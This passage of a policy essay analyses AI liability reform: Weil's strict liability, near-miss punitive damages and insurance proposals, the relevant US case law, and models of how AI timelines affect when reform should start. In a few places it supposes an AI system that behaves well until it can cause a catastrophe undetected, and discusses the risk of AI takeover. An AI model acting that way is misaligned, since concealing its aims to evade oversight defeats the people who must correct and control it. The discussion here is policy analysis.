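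The result in the last row depends entirely on how likely the developer thinks it is that nobody will collect. If it sees a 10% chance, it would spend about $25 million, and at 90% it would spend less than $3 million. So a developer with short timelines has less to fear from the same lawsuit than one with long timelines. This is a serious problem for Weil, because many of the people who expect transformative AI soonest work at the companies building it.

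A developer might doubt that anyone will collect damages from it. It might expect a catastrophe that bankrupts it or stops the courts from working. It might expect the government to take over advanced AI, and Weil himself says liability starts to break down if AI is nationalised. Or it might expect to become too powerful for a court to control. Any of these expectations can weaken the incentive, even if it turns out to be wrong.

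Short timelines can also raise the discount rate. A company that expects enormous profits from reaching powerful AI first may want a 30% annual return. At that rate, a six-year delay reduces the present value of the $50 million to about $10 million instead of $28 million, before accounting for the chance that it is never collected.

On the other hand, a company that expects to be immensely rich after transformative AI arrives may expect victims to have no trouble collecting damages. Lawsuits also hurt companies long before judgment. Ramakrishnan quotes a claim that, in several studies, the threat to their reputation deterred companies more than the money they might lose in court. Bad publicity starts when a victim files suit, so the six-year delay hardly affects it. OpenAI restricted discussion of suicide with teenagers after Adam Raine's parents sued, which is consistent with lawsuits influencing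 companies before judgment.

In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, one reader worried that a company might gain control of the future before the courts could resolve such an enormous case. Weil endorsed a narrower version of this worry, that his framework works badly if companies expect few near misses. That doesn't address the courts' delay, which his insurance requirement handles better.

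### How insurance brings the cost forward

Weil would require a company to have enough liability insurance before it deploys a potentially dangerous system, with more coverage for more dangerous capabilities. The company would pay the premium before deployment, even if it assumed that no court would ever collect damages from it. He would also require insurance before training, based on the capabilities the company expects the system to have, so that the company considers the cost of the risk when deciding whether to build the system.

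In the same illustration, suppose an insurer agrees that there is a 50% chance the developer will have to pay, but expects courts to keep enforcing judgments. It earns 4% a year on the premiums while it waits for claims. The precaution then reduces the insurer's expected payout by about $40 million in today's money. If competition passes that saving on as a lower premium, the developer's incentive rises from $14 million to $40 million. A strict liability law that made payment almost certain would raise it to about $79 million.

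These figures hold only if the insurer can tell whether the precaution works. If it can't, a careful developer pays the same premium as a careless one and has no reason to take the precaution. Weil accepts that insurers would need better ways to test how dangerous a model is.

Insurance also helps with developers who don't believe in the risk. Weil's example is Yann LeCun, then at Meta, who dismisses the idea that AI could cause human extinction. The threat of punishment may not do much to deter a company that considers the risk imaginary, but the company would still have to find an insurer willing to cover it, or investors willing to set aside enough money to pay claims. An insurer has reason to be cautious because it loses money if it underestimates the risk. It would charge too little if it also expected transformative AI to prevent claims, but insurers seem less likely than developers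 to expect that.

The harm in the illustration is about as large as insurance can cover. Weil told Filan in 2024 that policies tended to cover at most around $10 billion. He would start by treating larger harms as uninsurable and charging for them through punitive damages, then raise the limit for any company that bought more coverage.

### If the law arrives late

Suppose a legislature passes Weil's law after a company has trained a model but before the model has hurt anyone. The law can't influence the training, but the company can still respond. If customers use the model through the company's own servers, the company can restrict it, add safeguards or withdraw it. But if the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it can't take back the copies, so the law can do very little about that model.

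A law passed after the harm can't prevent that harm. It could help the victims, but only if it is retroactive, meaning that it applies to conduct from before it passed. American courts presume that a statute isn't retroactive. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), Congress had given victims of sexual harassment at work a right to damages while one victim's appeal was pending, and the Supreme Court held that the new right didn't apply to her case. Courts will apply a federal statute that attaches new legal consequences to past events only if Congress clearly intended it to cover those events.

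Congress can overcome that presumption, and it did so with the Superfund law, which applied to waste dumped before it passed. In 1971, nine years before the law, a chemical company's waste went into a trench on a Missouri farm. A federal appeals court held in 1986 that the company had to pay for the clean-up and that making it pay was constitutional.

Superfund's purpose was to get old sites cleaned up, which is easier to defend than punishing companies for choices they can no longer change. In 1976 the Supreme Court upheld a law making coal companies pay benefits to miners who had developed lung disease before the law passed, because this spread the cost of the disease to the companies that had profited from the miners' work. But the Court said it would hesitate to approve retroactive liability based on deterrence, which is Weil's main justification for his proposal. In *Landgraf* the Court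 warned that retroactive punitive damages would raise a serious constitutional question. A law passed after the harm could therefore probably compensate some victims, but punitive damages for old near misses would be much harder to defend.

A developer that expected a retroactive law might take more care today. But it would have to expect both that legislators will pass one and that courts will uphold it, so the effect is probably small.

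A legislature can also pass a law well before it takes effect. Companies then have time to prepare, but the law affects them only if they believe it will survive. Suppose a strict liability statute would raise the chance of having to pay from 50% to 90%. A developer that was certain the statute would survive would spend about $25 million on the precaution in the illustration, up from $14 million. If it saw an even chance of repeal before the start date, it would spend about $20 million. Colorado replaced its AI Act before the original took effect, which gives companies some reason to doubt laws with distant start dates.

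It also matters whether a new law covers systems released after its start date or harms that occur after it. In the EU, a system released on 8 December 2026 will still come under the old product liability rules, which gives companies a reason to release early. Legislators could remove that reason by covering any harm after the start date, whenever the company released the system. But companies that had published model weights before the law passed could then object that it was retroactive.

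### Notice and the limits on punitive damages

In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court also held that a company must have fair notice of which conduct could bring punishment and how severe the punishment could be. BMW had sold a repainted car as new, and the buyer won $4,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages. The Court ruled the punitive award excessive. Courts reviewing such awards should consider how blameworthy the conduct was, how the award compares with the harm, and what penalties the law sets for similar misconduct.

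Weil told Filan that a statute might provide much of the required notice. A legislature could specify which AI risks lead to punitive damages and how juries should calculate those damages, so that developers would know before they trained a model. A court that introduced the same rule in its first AI case would be punishing a company that had no warning.

A statute would do less to overcome the limit on the size of punitive awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court threw out $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that the ratio between the two can rarely exceed single digits. The $2 billion in punitive damages in the drug trial is 200 times the compensation.

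Ten years before *State Farm*, the Court had upheld punitive damages 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions of dollars. That reasoning could support large awards for near misses, but in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) the Court said that the potential harm has to be harm to the claimant, and that a jury can't use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the case. Almost all of the $2 billion represents danger to people who weren't in the drug trial, so on a straightforward reading of *Williams*, the participants couldn't recover that part, even if the company had clear warning from a statute.

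A legislature might avoid this problem by making the company pay the $2 billion to the state as a fine. The Constitution also forbids excessive fines, but a fine wouldn't depend on how much harm one group of claimants had suffered. A fine would make Weil's proposal more like the regulation he regards as secondary.

### Companies that can't pay

A company can't lose more than it owns, so once a possible harm is large enough to bankrupt it, a larger harm wouldn't increase its losses. Ramakrishnan argues that this makes strict liability worse than negligence for the largest risks, because a company that causes such a harm loses everything under strict liability, however careful it was. Under negligence, it might survive if it convinces a jury that it took reasonable care.

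His example is a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model has a 2% chance of causing $200 billion in damage. The developer can choose between three levels of safety, and the table shows what each would cost.

| Safety measures | Cost of the measures | Chance of catastrophe | Expected cost to the developer under strict liability | Expected cost including all the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
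| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Strict liability leads the developer to choose the basic measures, although society would be far better off with the comprehensive ones. If the court instead applies negligence and counts the advanced measures as reasonable care, the developer can spend $50 million and owe nothing, which is cheaper than the basic measures at $60 million. Negligence is better in this case, as Ramakrishnan says.

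But his example also shows how little negligence liability can do. The comprehensive measures cost $200 million, and the developer's expected loss if it does nothing is only $100 million. A rule that only threatens to take the developer's assets after the catastrophe therefore cannot make those measures worth buying, although he writes that negligence liability would give the developer a significant incentive to adopt them too.

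Weil agrees that ordinary compensation can't deal with harms this large. He proposes charging for the risk earlier, through liability for near misses and through insurance premiums. He rejects the Price-Anderson Act as a model because its cap on liability removes the incentive to prevent the worst accidents. He thinks a cap makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims.

Weil's proposal doesn't completely remove the problem. Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people. At $10 million per life, the expected cost is $80 billion, eight times the largest insurance policies he described. A single near miss could therefore bankrupt a small developer.

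The period between the harm and the judgment is dangerous too. Ramakrishnan warns that a company expecting a ruinous judgment may "gamble for resurrection", taking bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. An AI developer could do this by racing faster towards superhuman AI. The longer the case lasts, the more time it has to gamble. Ramakrishnan thinks a negligence rule would reduce the temptation somewhat, because the company might still win its case and further recklessness could turn the jury against it. He also suggests that legislatures consider making directors personally liable after certain catastrophes if they failed to hire independent experts to investigate the risks.

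Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes another proposal, "shared residual liability", in which AI companies bear some of the cost of one another's catastrophes. Each company would then gain from making the whole industry safer and from sharing its safety research. But the industry's money is limited too. Weil made this point about a similar proposal to let victims collect from any of several responsible parties, which he estimated would increase the largest harm that could be paid for by less than a factor of ten.

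### Catastrophes without near misses

Punitive damages for near misses work only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Weil gives the example of 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe. Punitive damages could then cover a catastrophe 1,000 times larger than the largest insurable harm. With insurance topping out at $10 billion, that comes to $10 trillion, or a million deaths at $10 million each. If there were only ten near misses per catastrophe, the limit would be $100 billion, or 10,000 deaths. Punitive damages could cover human extinction only if there were about eight million near misses for every extinction event.

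The award in Weil's drug trial example depends on the same ratio. A 0.2% risk means one catastrophe in 500 deployments. If nearly all the others were near misses, awards of $2 billion would be about right. If only a tenth were, there would be about 50 near misses per catastrophe, and each award would have to be about $20 billion. The formula gives that larger figure if C_T is the harm the company expected beforehand, as Weil defines it. But he also suggests using the harm the system has actually done, which would leave the award at $2 billion, so companies would pay only a tenth of the cost of the risk.

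The most worrying case is an AI system clever enough to behave well until it can succeed at something catastrophic, which might cause no smaller harms for anyone to sue over first. Weil thinks limited failures are still likely. Some systems will have narrow goals and no reason to avoid getting caught. Others may act before they are ready because they expect developers to change their goals in further training. He also argues that even if one system would produce no near misses, a slightly different one probably would, and a developer can't be sure beforehand which it is building.

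Weil's proposal can work even if no near misses happen, as long as companies think they are likely enough to justify precautions. In principle, it could succeed without anyone paying punitive damages. But Weil admits that companies might learn to prevent the small harms without reducing the risk of a catastrophe.

The July attack on Hugging Face is some evidence that dangerous systems fail in limited ways first. It doesn't show how many such failures to expect for each catastrophe, and a company could reasonably guess ten or 1,000. If near misses turn out to be rare, Weil would consider requiring developers to get official approval before release, much as drug companies do.

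## How short and long timelines change the urgency

Shorter timelines make it more urgent to start reforming liability law, but only up to a point. Losing a year does the most damage when timelines are neither very short nor very long. If transformative AI will probably arrive next year, a law that takes four years will almost certainly be late, and starting a few months sooner hardly helps. If the technology is probably decades away, even a slow start leaves plenty of time.

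### What a year's delay costs

A simple model shows roughly where. It is an invented illustration, not a forecast that anyone has published. Suppose that transformative AI, for as long as it hasn't arrived, has the same chance of arriving every year, and that its median date is m years away. If reform takes L years from the start of work until it applies, then:

chance that reform comes first = 2^(−L/m)

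The chance that transformative AI still hasn't arrived halves every m years, where m is the median time until it arrives, so a reform that takes 2m years has a one-in-four chance of being in time. The table assumes that reform takes four years, roughly as long as the EU's revised Product Liability Directive took from proposal to application.

| Median arrival | Chance that reform comes first if work starts now | If work starts in a year | Cost of waiting |
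|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year away | 6% | 3% | 3 percentage points |
| 2 years away | 25% | 18% | 7 points |
| 4 years away | 50% | 42% | 8 points |
| 10 years away | 76% | 71% | 5 points |
| 24 years away | 89% | 87% | 2.5 points |

Waiting a year makes a difference only if transformative AI arrives in the fifth year from now, when a law started today would already apply but one started next year wouldn't. That is unlikely with a one-year median, because the technology will probably have arrived earlier, and with a 24-year median, because it will probably arrive much later. Waiting does the most harm when the median is about three years away and the chance of arrival is 20% a year. It then lowers the chance that the law applies in time by just over 8 percentage points.

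Starting a year late on a law with a four-year lead time should matter about equally little to a forecaster who expects transformative AI next year and one who expects it in 2050. The forecaster with the short timeline should look for something faster, because delaying a quick measure matters most when timelines are very short. With a median forecast of one year, a law with a one-year lead time, like California's SB 53, would have a 50% chance of being in time, and waiting a year would cut that to 25%.

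Legislators can compare the harm that waiting might allow with the harm that a premature law might do. With a median timeline of four years, starting now is worthwhile if the harm from a premature law is less than 8% of the harm a timely law would prevent. With a median of 24 years, the threshold falls to 2.5%.

### What the model leaves out

For people with long timelines, assuming the same chance of AGI every year overstates the chance that it arrives early. People who expect AGI in the 2050s often think it depends on discoveries nobody has made yet, so for them the yearly chance starts low and rises. The Forecasting Research Institute panel's answers imply a median of about 2057 and a 20% chance by 2039, whereas a constant yearly chance with the same median would give about 25%. So for someone with long timelines, waiting a year now matters even less than the table suggests.

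The table is closer to what forecasters believe for short timelines. On Ord's reading, Kokotajlo's forecast gave a 35% chance of arrival during the presidential term from 2029 to 2033, or about 9% a year if it is spread evenly. A law that takes four years and is started this month would apply from December 2030, in the middle of that term, so waiting a year would raise the chance of arrival before the law applies by about 9 percentage points.

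The model also assumes every attempt at reform succeeds, but the AI Liability Directive and SB 1047 both failed. If only one attempt in four becomes law and the median timeline is four years, a year's delay lowers the chance of reform in time by 2 percentage points instead of 8.

If developers need to know the rules a year before they release a system, the table's "in a year" column applies even to reformers who start today.

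Finally, the model assigns no value to a late law, which is too pessimistic, because the law could still make companies restrict systems that run on their own servers. Partial reform can also help. A court ruling that AI systems are products would make some developers more careful even if Congress passed nothing.

### Whether national policy can matter before 2030

In 2022, some people working on AI governance were about 70% confident that national policy wouldn't have strong positive effects if AGI came before 2030. They set a high bar for strong effects, such as forcing companies to keep their most advanced models on isolated computers during training. They argued that governments are slow and that the United States would act on catastrophic risks only with strong public support, which would probably take more than seven years to build. They thought that anyone with short timelines should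 spend more effort persuading the companies directly.

Four years later, their conclusion has held up better than their reasoning. No national law meets that bar. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, reviewed almost two years of lobbying since the release of ChatGPT and judged that the political opening had been too small for what campaigners wanted. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on 2 December that there was still no comprehensive federal legislation.

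The federal government has at least changed its attitude to testing. In June 2025 the Trump administration removed "safety" from the name of the government's AI testing body. Less than a year later, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, Google, Microsoft and xAI said they would give it early access to their models for review. This arrangement is useful, but it is voluntary, so a company can withdraw when review is most needed.

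Public support came much sooner than the pessimists of 2022 expected, but turning it into law has been slow. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast). In September 2026 Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. By November 2026 AI had become a major issue in the congressional elections.

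Liability reform depends less on national policy than most AI regulation does, because the states can change tort law without Congress. State legislatures may soon be more willing to do so. Lau and colleagues write that Democrats took full control of six more states in November and now have 30 governors.

But the federal government can hinder state reform. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a bill that would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and given whistleblowers a right to sue. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote in February that it was "categorically opposed". The bill didn't seem to bother voters, who in June chose Fiefia over a sitting state senator by more than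 two to one in the Republican primary. He plans to propose it again.

Congress could also override state AI laws, which is called preemption. One House draft would freeze them for three years. Keith quotes Fiefia's objection that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The strength of that objection depends on the timeline. In the model above, the chance that transformative AI arrives during a three-year freeze is 65% if the median arrival time is two years, 41% if it is four years and 8% if it is 24 years. The effect on liability law also depends on a bill's wording. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have limited new state rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, a list that does not include liability for harm.

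### Actions that make sense on any timeline

Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, argued in *Why AGI timeline research discourse might be overrated* (2022) that the right actions are mostly the same whether AGI is near or far. He made an exception for extremes, such as one year versus a hundred. Otherwise, he thought people should work through a list of sensible measures as fast as possible, including improving risk assessment and starting serious AI regulation.

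One reader replied that timelines still affect how much to spend. If AGI is twice as likely to arrive in the next ten years, a measure that helps only if it arrives in that time is worth twice as much. By the same reasoning, shorter timelines make slow projects less valuable. Another comment points out that a technology that takes 30 years to have its effect loses more than half its importance if the median forecast for AGI is 20 years away.

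Both sides of this exchange are right about liability. Starting now gives reform a better chance than starting next year under every median in the table, so Brundage's advice holds if starting early does no harm. But the gain is about three times as large under a four-year median as under a 24-year one, so a legislator who can pass only one or two difficult bills in a session needs to know which median is closer to the truth.

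Brundage later changed his mind about forecasting. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* (October 2024), he still thought many good policies were fairly independent of the exact timeline. But he had come to believe that most policymakers won't act unless they see the situation as urgent, so somebody has to show them credibly that it is.

If he is right, a law's lead time partly depends on the timeline, because legislators who believe in short timelines will work faster. The model would then underestimate the chance of timely reform on short timelines. For example, if the median timeline is two years and visible progress towards transformative AI cuts the lead time from four years to two, the chance that reform comes first rises from 25% to 50%. The evidence from 2026 is mixed, since members of Congress have drafted liability bills quickly but passed none of them.

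Brundage also expected dozens of companies to have systems capable of catastrophic harm within a few years. He thought this left little time to set up new institutions, so he wanted to look for ways to use existing legal powers. For liability, that would mean asking courts to apply products liability and the rule on abnormally dangerous activities to AI, and asking state attorneys general to use consumer law, before anyone builds a new compensation system. This can begin without a new statute, although the chatbot cases show that courts can also be slow.

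### Policies that governments might regret

Jack Clark of Anthropic thought short timelines might call for quite different policies. In *What if the timelines are correct?* (March 2025), he also listed "no regret" actions that he would support whether powerful AI arrived soon or later. These included independent testing of AI systems, better monitoring of AI's effects on the economy, more chip factories and power stations, and stronger security at AI companies.

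Clark was increasingly worried that powerful AI might arrive in late 2026 or 2027, and thought that in that case the measures he had listed would almost certainly not be enough. Governments might then want to make independent testing compulsory before release. But they could regret it if AI progress turned out to be slow, because compulsory testing is costly, slows development and risks a backlash, which he thought the fight over SB 1047 had previewed. The dilemma is real, although Clark has an interest in it because compulsory testing would slow down his own company.

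Clark doesn't discuss liability, but his distinction splits Weil's proposal awkwardly. Some reforms are close to no-regret measures, because companies and victims would both benefit from knowing whether an AI system is a product, and who pays when one company trains a model and another adapts it. Strict liability also adjusts somewhat to the harm that actually occurs, since a developer whose systems prove harmless pays no damages, though it still pays lawyers and insurers.

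Compulsory insurance and punitive damages for near misses are much closer to the policies Clark thinks governments might regret. Both charge a company for a catastrophe that hasn't happened, based on an estimate of how likely it was. If that estimate is far too high, the company pays for a danger that barely existed. But Weil relies on these two measures to deal with the largest risks, so removing them to avoid regret would also remove much of what might help on short timelines.

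Toby Ord thinks it is a common mistake to choose "a plan that minimises regret rather than maximises impact", according to the notes to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, a statute clarifying who is liable would do 2 units of good on any timeline. Weil's full package would do 20 units of good if transformative AI arrives within ten years and 4 units of harm if it doesn't. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the package does 8 units of good on average, four times as much as the clarification. It is the better choice on average whenever the chance of arrival within ten years is above 25%. Legislators who refuse to pass anything they might regret would still choose the clarification.

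Legislators might also regret only clarifying the law. If transformative AI arrived early, they would have missed 18 units of good, whereas they could lose at most 6 by choosing the package. Clark's phrase draws attention to the regret that comes from acting, which is only part of the problem. He recognised this when he asked whether his own list was enough.

### Why the shortest timeline may not matter most

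People who work on AI risk often argue for concentrating on very short timelines, because fewer people are preparing for them and the danger is greater. William MacAskill and Mia Taylor question this in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which they describe as a rough research note. They compare scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They ask how much good a person's efforts would do in each scenario, setting aside how likely it is.

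Preventing AI from taking over is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. MacAskill and Taylor therefore multiply the reduction in takeover risk by the value of the future without a takeover. To estimate that value, they multiply four probabilities, each of which assumes no takeover and good outcomes in the rows above it. Taylor's estimate comes first in each cell and MacAskill's second.

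| Chance of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding rule by fewer than 20 people | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
| Giving enough power to people with good enough values | 57%, 16% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| Avoiding serious failures of moral reflection or cooperation | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
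| Resulting value of the future | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.14, 0.043 |

Both of them rate the future highest if full automation comes in 2035. They think the 2027 scenario carries more risk that a few people will seize power in the United States, because AI would improve very suddenly. They think China is much more likely to be in the lead by 2045, which they see as a serious danger because they expect power to be more concentrated there.

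By Taylor's figures, preventing a takeover is worth 29% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, and by MacAskill's it is worth 54% more. Assuming the two scenarios are equally likely, someone should therefore concentrate on 2027 only if they could reduce the risk of takeover by that much more in that scenario. MacAskill and Taylor think that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well be able to do this. Funders probably can't, because it is hard to spend a lot of money well in a year or two. Resources would also be two to six times as large after eight years if they grew by 10% to 25% a year, the range Forethought gives for the effective altruism community's past growth.

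These numbers are fragile. Taylor and MacAskill differ by a factor of four or five on the value of the 2027 and 2035 futures, mostly because MacAskill is far less confident that people with good enough values will have power. Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 also multiply to 0.157, not 0.14, which would reduce the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to 75%. Both admit that they could easily have reached a different ranking on another day. Their method is more useful than their figures, because it shows that high risk alone doesn't make a scenario the best one to work on.

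### What the three scenarios mean for liability

The 2027 scenario is the easiest to judge because it ends in under 13 months. If work started today on a liability statute that took four years to come into force, the statute couldn't influence anything built before then, although lawsuits already under way might. In the 2035 scenario, the same statute would apply from the end of 2030, giving courts about five years to interpret it and companies time to get used to it. It would also help in the 2045 scenario, but a statute started in 2036 would help too.

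This makes the early 2030s the period in which starting now matters most. Liability may also be less useful on very long timelines. MacAskill and Taylor think government control of AI, which would weaken liability, becomes more likely as timelines lengthen. MacAskill also puts the chance that the United States reaches AGI before China at 95% in the 2027 scenario and 50% in the 2045 one. American courts would have little power over a Chinese developer with no customers or assets in the United States.

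Liability law can stay useful even after today's leading AI companies lose their lead. An agreement with OpenAI or Anthropic could be useless in 2035 if competitors have overtaken them, but a general rule on harm from AI systems would cover the competitors as well.

Longer timelines also give sympathetic politicians time to gain power. Forethought gives this as an example of a strategy that takes a long time to work, since candidates for state office may later reach more influential positions. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, has risen quite quickly, and Crowell & Moring list him among the incoming members of the House. His plans for Congress include independently verified safety standards and fines for companies that violate them, though the firm doesn't mention a right for victims to sue.

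### Reasons to act on short or long timelines

Several other considerations affect which timelines to act on, and a few of them apply differently to liability than to most AI safety work.

The stages of legislation have to follow one another, so ten times as much lobbying in the last year can't make up for ten years of neglect. People commonly argue for preparing for short timelines first, because they can always switch to long-term plans if AI turns out to be slow. That reasoning works for a researcher choosing a project, but it works badly for legislation.

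It is also easier to plan for a world that resembles today's. A lawyer drafting for 2028 knows roughly which companies will matter, how they sell their systems and who will be president. Text drafted for 2040 should be kept general because the lawyer knows none of this.

People's views on how dangerous AI is can affect whether they plan for short or long timelines. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely overall may expect most of the danger to come from AI arriving unusually early, when nobody is ready, and so concentrate on measures that take effect quickly. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely may decide that the world has a real chance of avoiding it only if timelines are long, and so put more effort into slow reforms like a new liability law.

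The strongest practical reason to plan for later dates is that Trump can veto bills until January 2029, about 25 months from now. Waiting for his successor would improve the chance of having a law in time only if it made the bill likely enough to pass to make up for the delay. Suppose a federal liability bill has a 20% chance today. In the simple model, its chance under the next president would have to be at least 23% on a ten-year median, 29% on a four-year median and 41%, about double today's chance, on a two-year median. Someone with a ten-year median could easily believe that a new president would add three percentage points.

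Reformers can try both now and in 2029, though a failure now could make the second attempt harder. Support for reform outside Congress could also grow in the meantime. Lau and colleagues mention that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for AI liability rules in November.

### The trouble with planning around one date

These comparisons are misleading if planners treat a single date as a deadline. *Enough about AI timelines* criticises people who drop projects that might not peak until 2029, then spend months looking for something quicker that is usually worse. They act as though work counts only if they finish it before the median date, even though the forecast puts half the probability after that date. A reformer who abandoned a four-year effort to change liability law because of a 2029 median would be making the same mistake.

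Averaging forecasts into one date can also create false confidence. Suppose a legislator trusts two forecasters equally, one with a median two years away and the other with a median 24 years away. The average of their medians is 13 years, which would give a four-year reform an 81% chance of being in time. But the chance is 25% on the first forecast and 89% on the second, which averages to 57%. Using the single date therefore puts the chance of being late at 19% instead of 43%. It makes much less difference to the estimated effect of waiting a year, which lowers the chance of being in time by 4 points on the 13-year median and by 5 points if the legislator averages the two forecasters' results.

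In *Broad Timelines*, Ord recommends planning for the whole range of plausible dates. Writing in March 2026, he gave transformative AI an 80% chance of arriving in 3 to 100 years, with a median of 2038. He gave it only about a 20% chance of arriving within five years, so he reckons that a project that takes five years to produce results keeps 80% of its value. By that reasoning, a five-year liability reform is well worth attempting despite a one-in-five chance of being too late. The constant-chance model gives a similar figure of 75% if the median is 12 years away.

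Ord also warns against using uncertainty as an excuse to pick the most convenient date. If experts told a mayor that a nearby volcano had a 20% chance of erupting within a year, she couldn't ignore them just because it probably wouldn't erupt. She also couldn't wait for certainty, which might come only with the eruption. A legislature that postpones liability reform until forecasters agree would be much like a mayor who waits for certainty.

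One commenter on Ord's essay accepts his argument but still thinks most people should focus on short timelines. The commenter gives full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five, and believes that work that assumes short timelines usually stays useful if AI comes later. Whether liability reform stays useful depends on how lawmakers write the rules. A ruling that AI systems are products, for example, would be as useful in 2040 as in 2028.

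A law tied to current technology would become outdated sooner. The FRONTIER Act and Fiefia's bill both apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. By 2035 ordinary companies might routinely use that much, or a better method might produce dangerous systems with far less. Legislators who want one law to work whether advanced AI arrives early or late could define its scope by what a system can do or the harm it causes, or let a regulator change the threshold as the technology changes.

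## The case for waiting

Anyone drafting an AI liability law today must do so without knowing which systems will matter, what harm they will do or who could have prevented it. Some legal scholars consider this a good reason to wait, but they disagree about what should happen in the meantime. One would leave liability questions to judges, while another wants Congress to stop the states from acting at all.

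### Too little knowledge or too little time

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British academic David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is young, society can easily change its course, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, businesses and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. He cited an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the worst problem was dust from untarred roads. A law based on that advice would have focused on dust rather than the more serious harms that became clear later.

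The pacing problem, which the American law professor Gary Marchant analysed in 2011, arises when a legislature acts too slowly to keep up with technology, even if it knows exactly what to do. Collingridge's dilemma would remain even if the legislature could pass a law overnight. Starting early helps with the pacing problem but makes the dilemma worse, because legislators know less at that stage.

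Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions they could easily correct, and he didn't conclude that they should wait. So early reform is easier to defend if legislators can undo it.

### Whether AI's norms are too young

Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, supported a federal moratorium on state AI rules in 2025. Weil (2025) summarises and answers his argument in *The case for AI liability*. Frazier thinks it is too soon to rely on existing tort law because society's norms about AI are still forming and nobody fully understands the technology. He also doubts that judges and state governments have the expertise to apply liability consistently, and fears that dozens of different state rules would hold back innovation and hurt small developers most.

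The point about norms is a good objection to negligence. Courts judge reasonable care partly by what other careful companies do, which is difficult if the industry has no settled practices. Weil agrees that negligence suits AI badly, but he concludes that legislatures should adopt strict liability. Legislators would then decide only who pays for harm. They wouldn't need to know whether more testing or a different system design would prevent more of it, because developers would work out which precautions were worth the cost.

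Weil also thinks disagreement about the risks makes liability more useful. Compulsory testing costs a company money even if its system is harmless, so legislators have to agree about the danger before they impose it. Under strict liability, a developer whose system hurts nobody pays no damages. Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, add that courts make the key decisions after the harm, when they know more about what the system did than a regulator could have known beforehand.

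Knowing the outcome can also mislead a jury. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people to judge whether a city should take precautions against a flood. Three quarters of those who judged before any flood thought one was too unlikely to justify the precautions. Most of those told that a flood had happened thought the city had been negligent not to take them.

Strict liability largely avoids this problem for ordinary compensation, because the jury doesn't have to decide whether the developer should have foreseen the harm. But the punitive damages and insurance requirement that Weil proposes depend on estimates of how likely a catastrophe was, so his reply to Frazier is much weaker when applied to them.

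Weil has a better answer to the worry about conflicting state rules. Keith reports that at a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, complained about laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they need to do it. Strict liability laws can't conflict like that, because they don't specify how developers must build anything. Weil goes too far when he says that strict liability avoids a patchwork entirely. States could define AI differently or hold different companies responsible, and compulsory insurance would give companies another set of rules to follow in each state. Weil himself sees a case for a single federal liability rule.

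### Whether judges already have the tools

Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, makes a broader argument against new statutes in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). He contends that judges can already deal with AI by applying the general law of negligence, defective products, fraud and contract to new facts case by case. When legislators write special rules for a new technology, he argues, they know too little, the biggest companies shape the rules to suit themselves, and the rules stay in force long after the technology has changed.

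One of Dickinson's examples is the elevator. Courts applied the ordinary duty of reasonable care to early elevators, and legislatures then added detailed rules. Minnesota required elevator operators to have a licence, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. New York banned women from operating elevators before 7 a.m. These laws look silly, but Dickinson's footnotes also mention laws requiring safety clutches and automatic doors, which seem sensible. We can't conclude from the laws that look worst today that passengers would have been better off with no elevator laws at all.

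The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is a better example for his argument. Congress wrote it in the 1980s to stop hacking, when few people used computers. Once most people did, prosecutors could argue that employees broke the law by using a work computer against company policy. Courts disagreed about this for decades, until the Supreme Court narrowed the act in 2021 by six votes to three. Congress could make the same mistake with its current bills on AI agents that hack.

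Dickinson lists several things judges could do when nobody can trace an injury to a particular human error:

- They could presume that the developer was careless if such accidents normally happen only through carelessness, and make it prove otherwise. A federal court let claims over suddenly accelerating Toyota cars proceed even though the claimant's expert couldn't identify the exact software fault.
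- They could adopt a proposal by the law professor Mihailis Diamantis and treat an AI system as reasonable if it does less harm than the weighted average of all the people and AI systems doing the same task.
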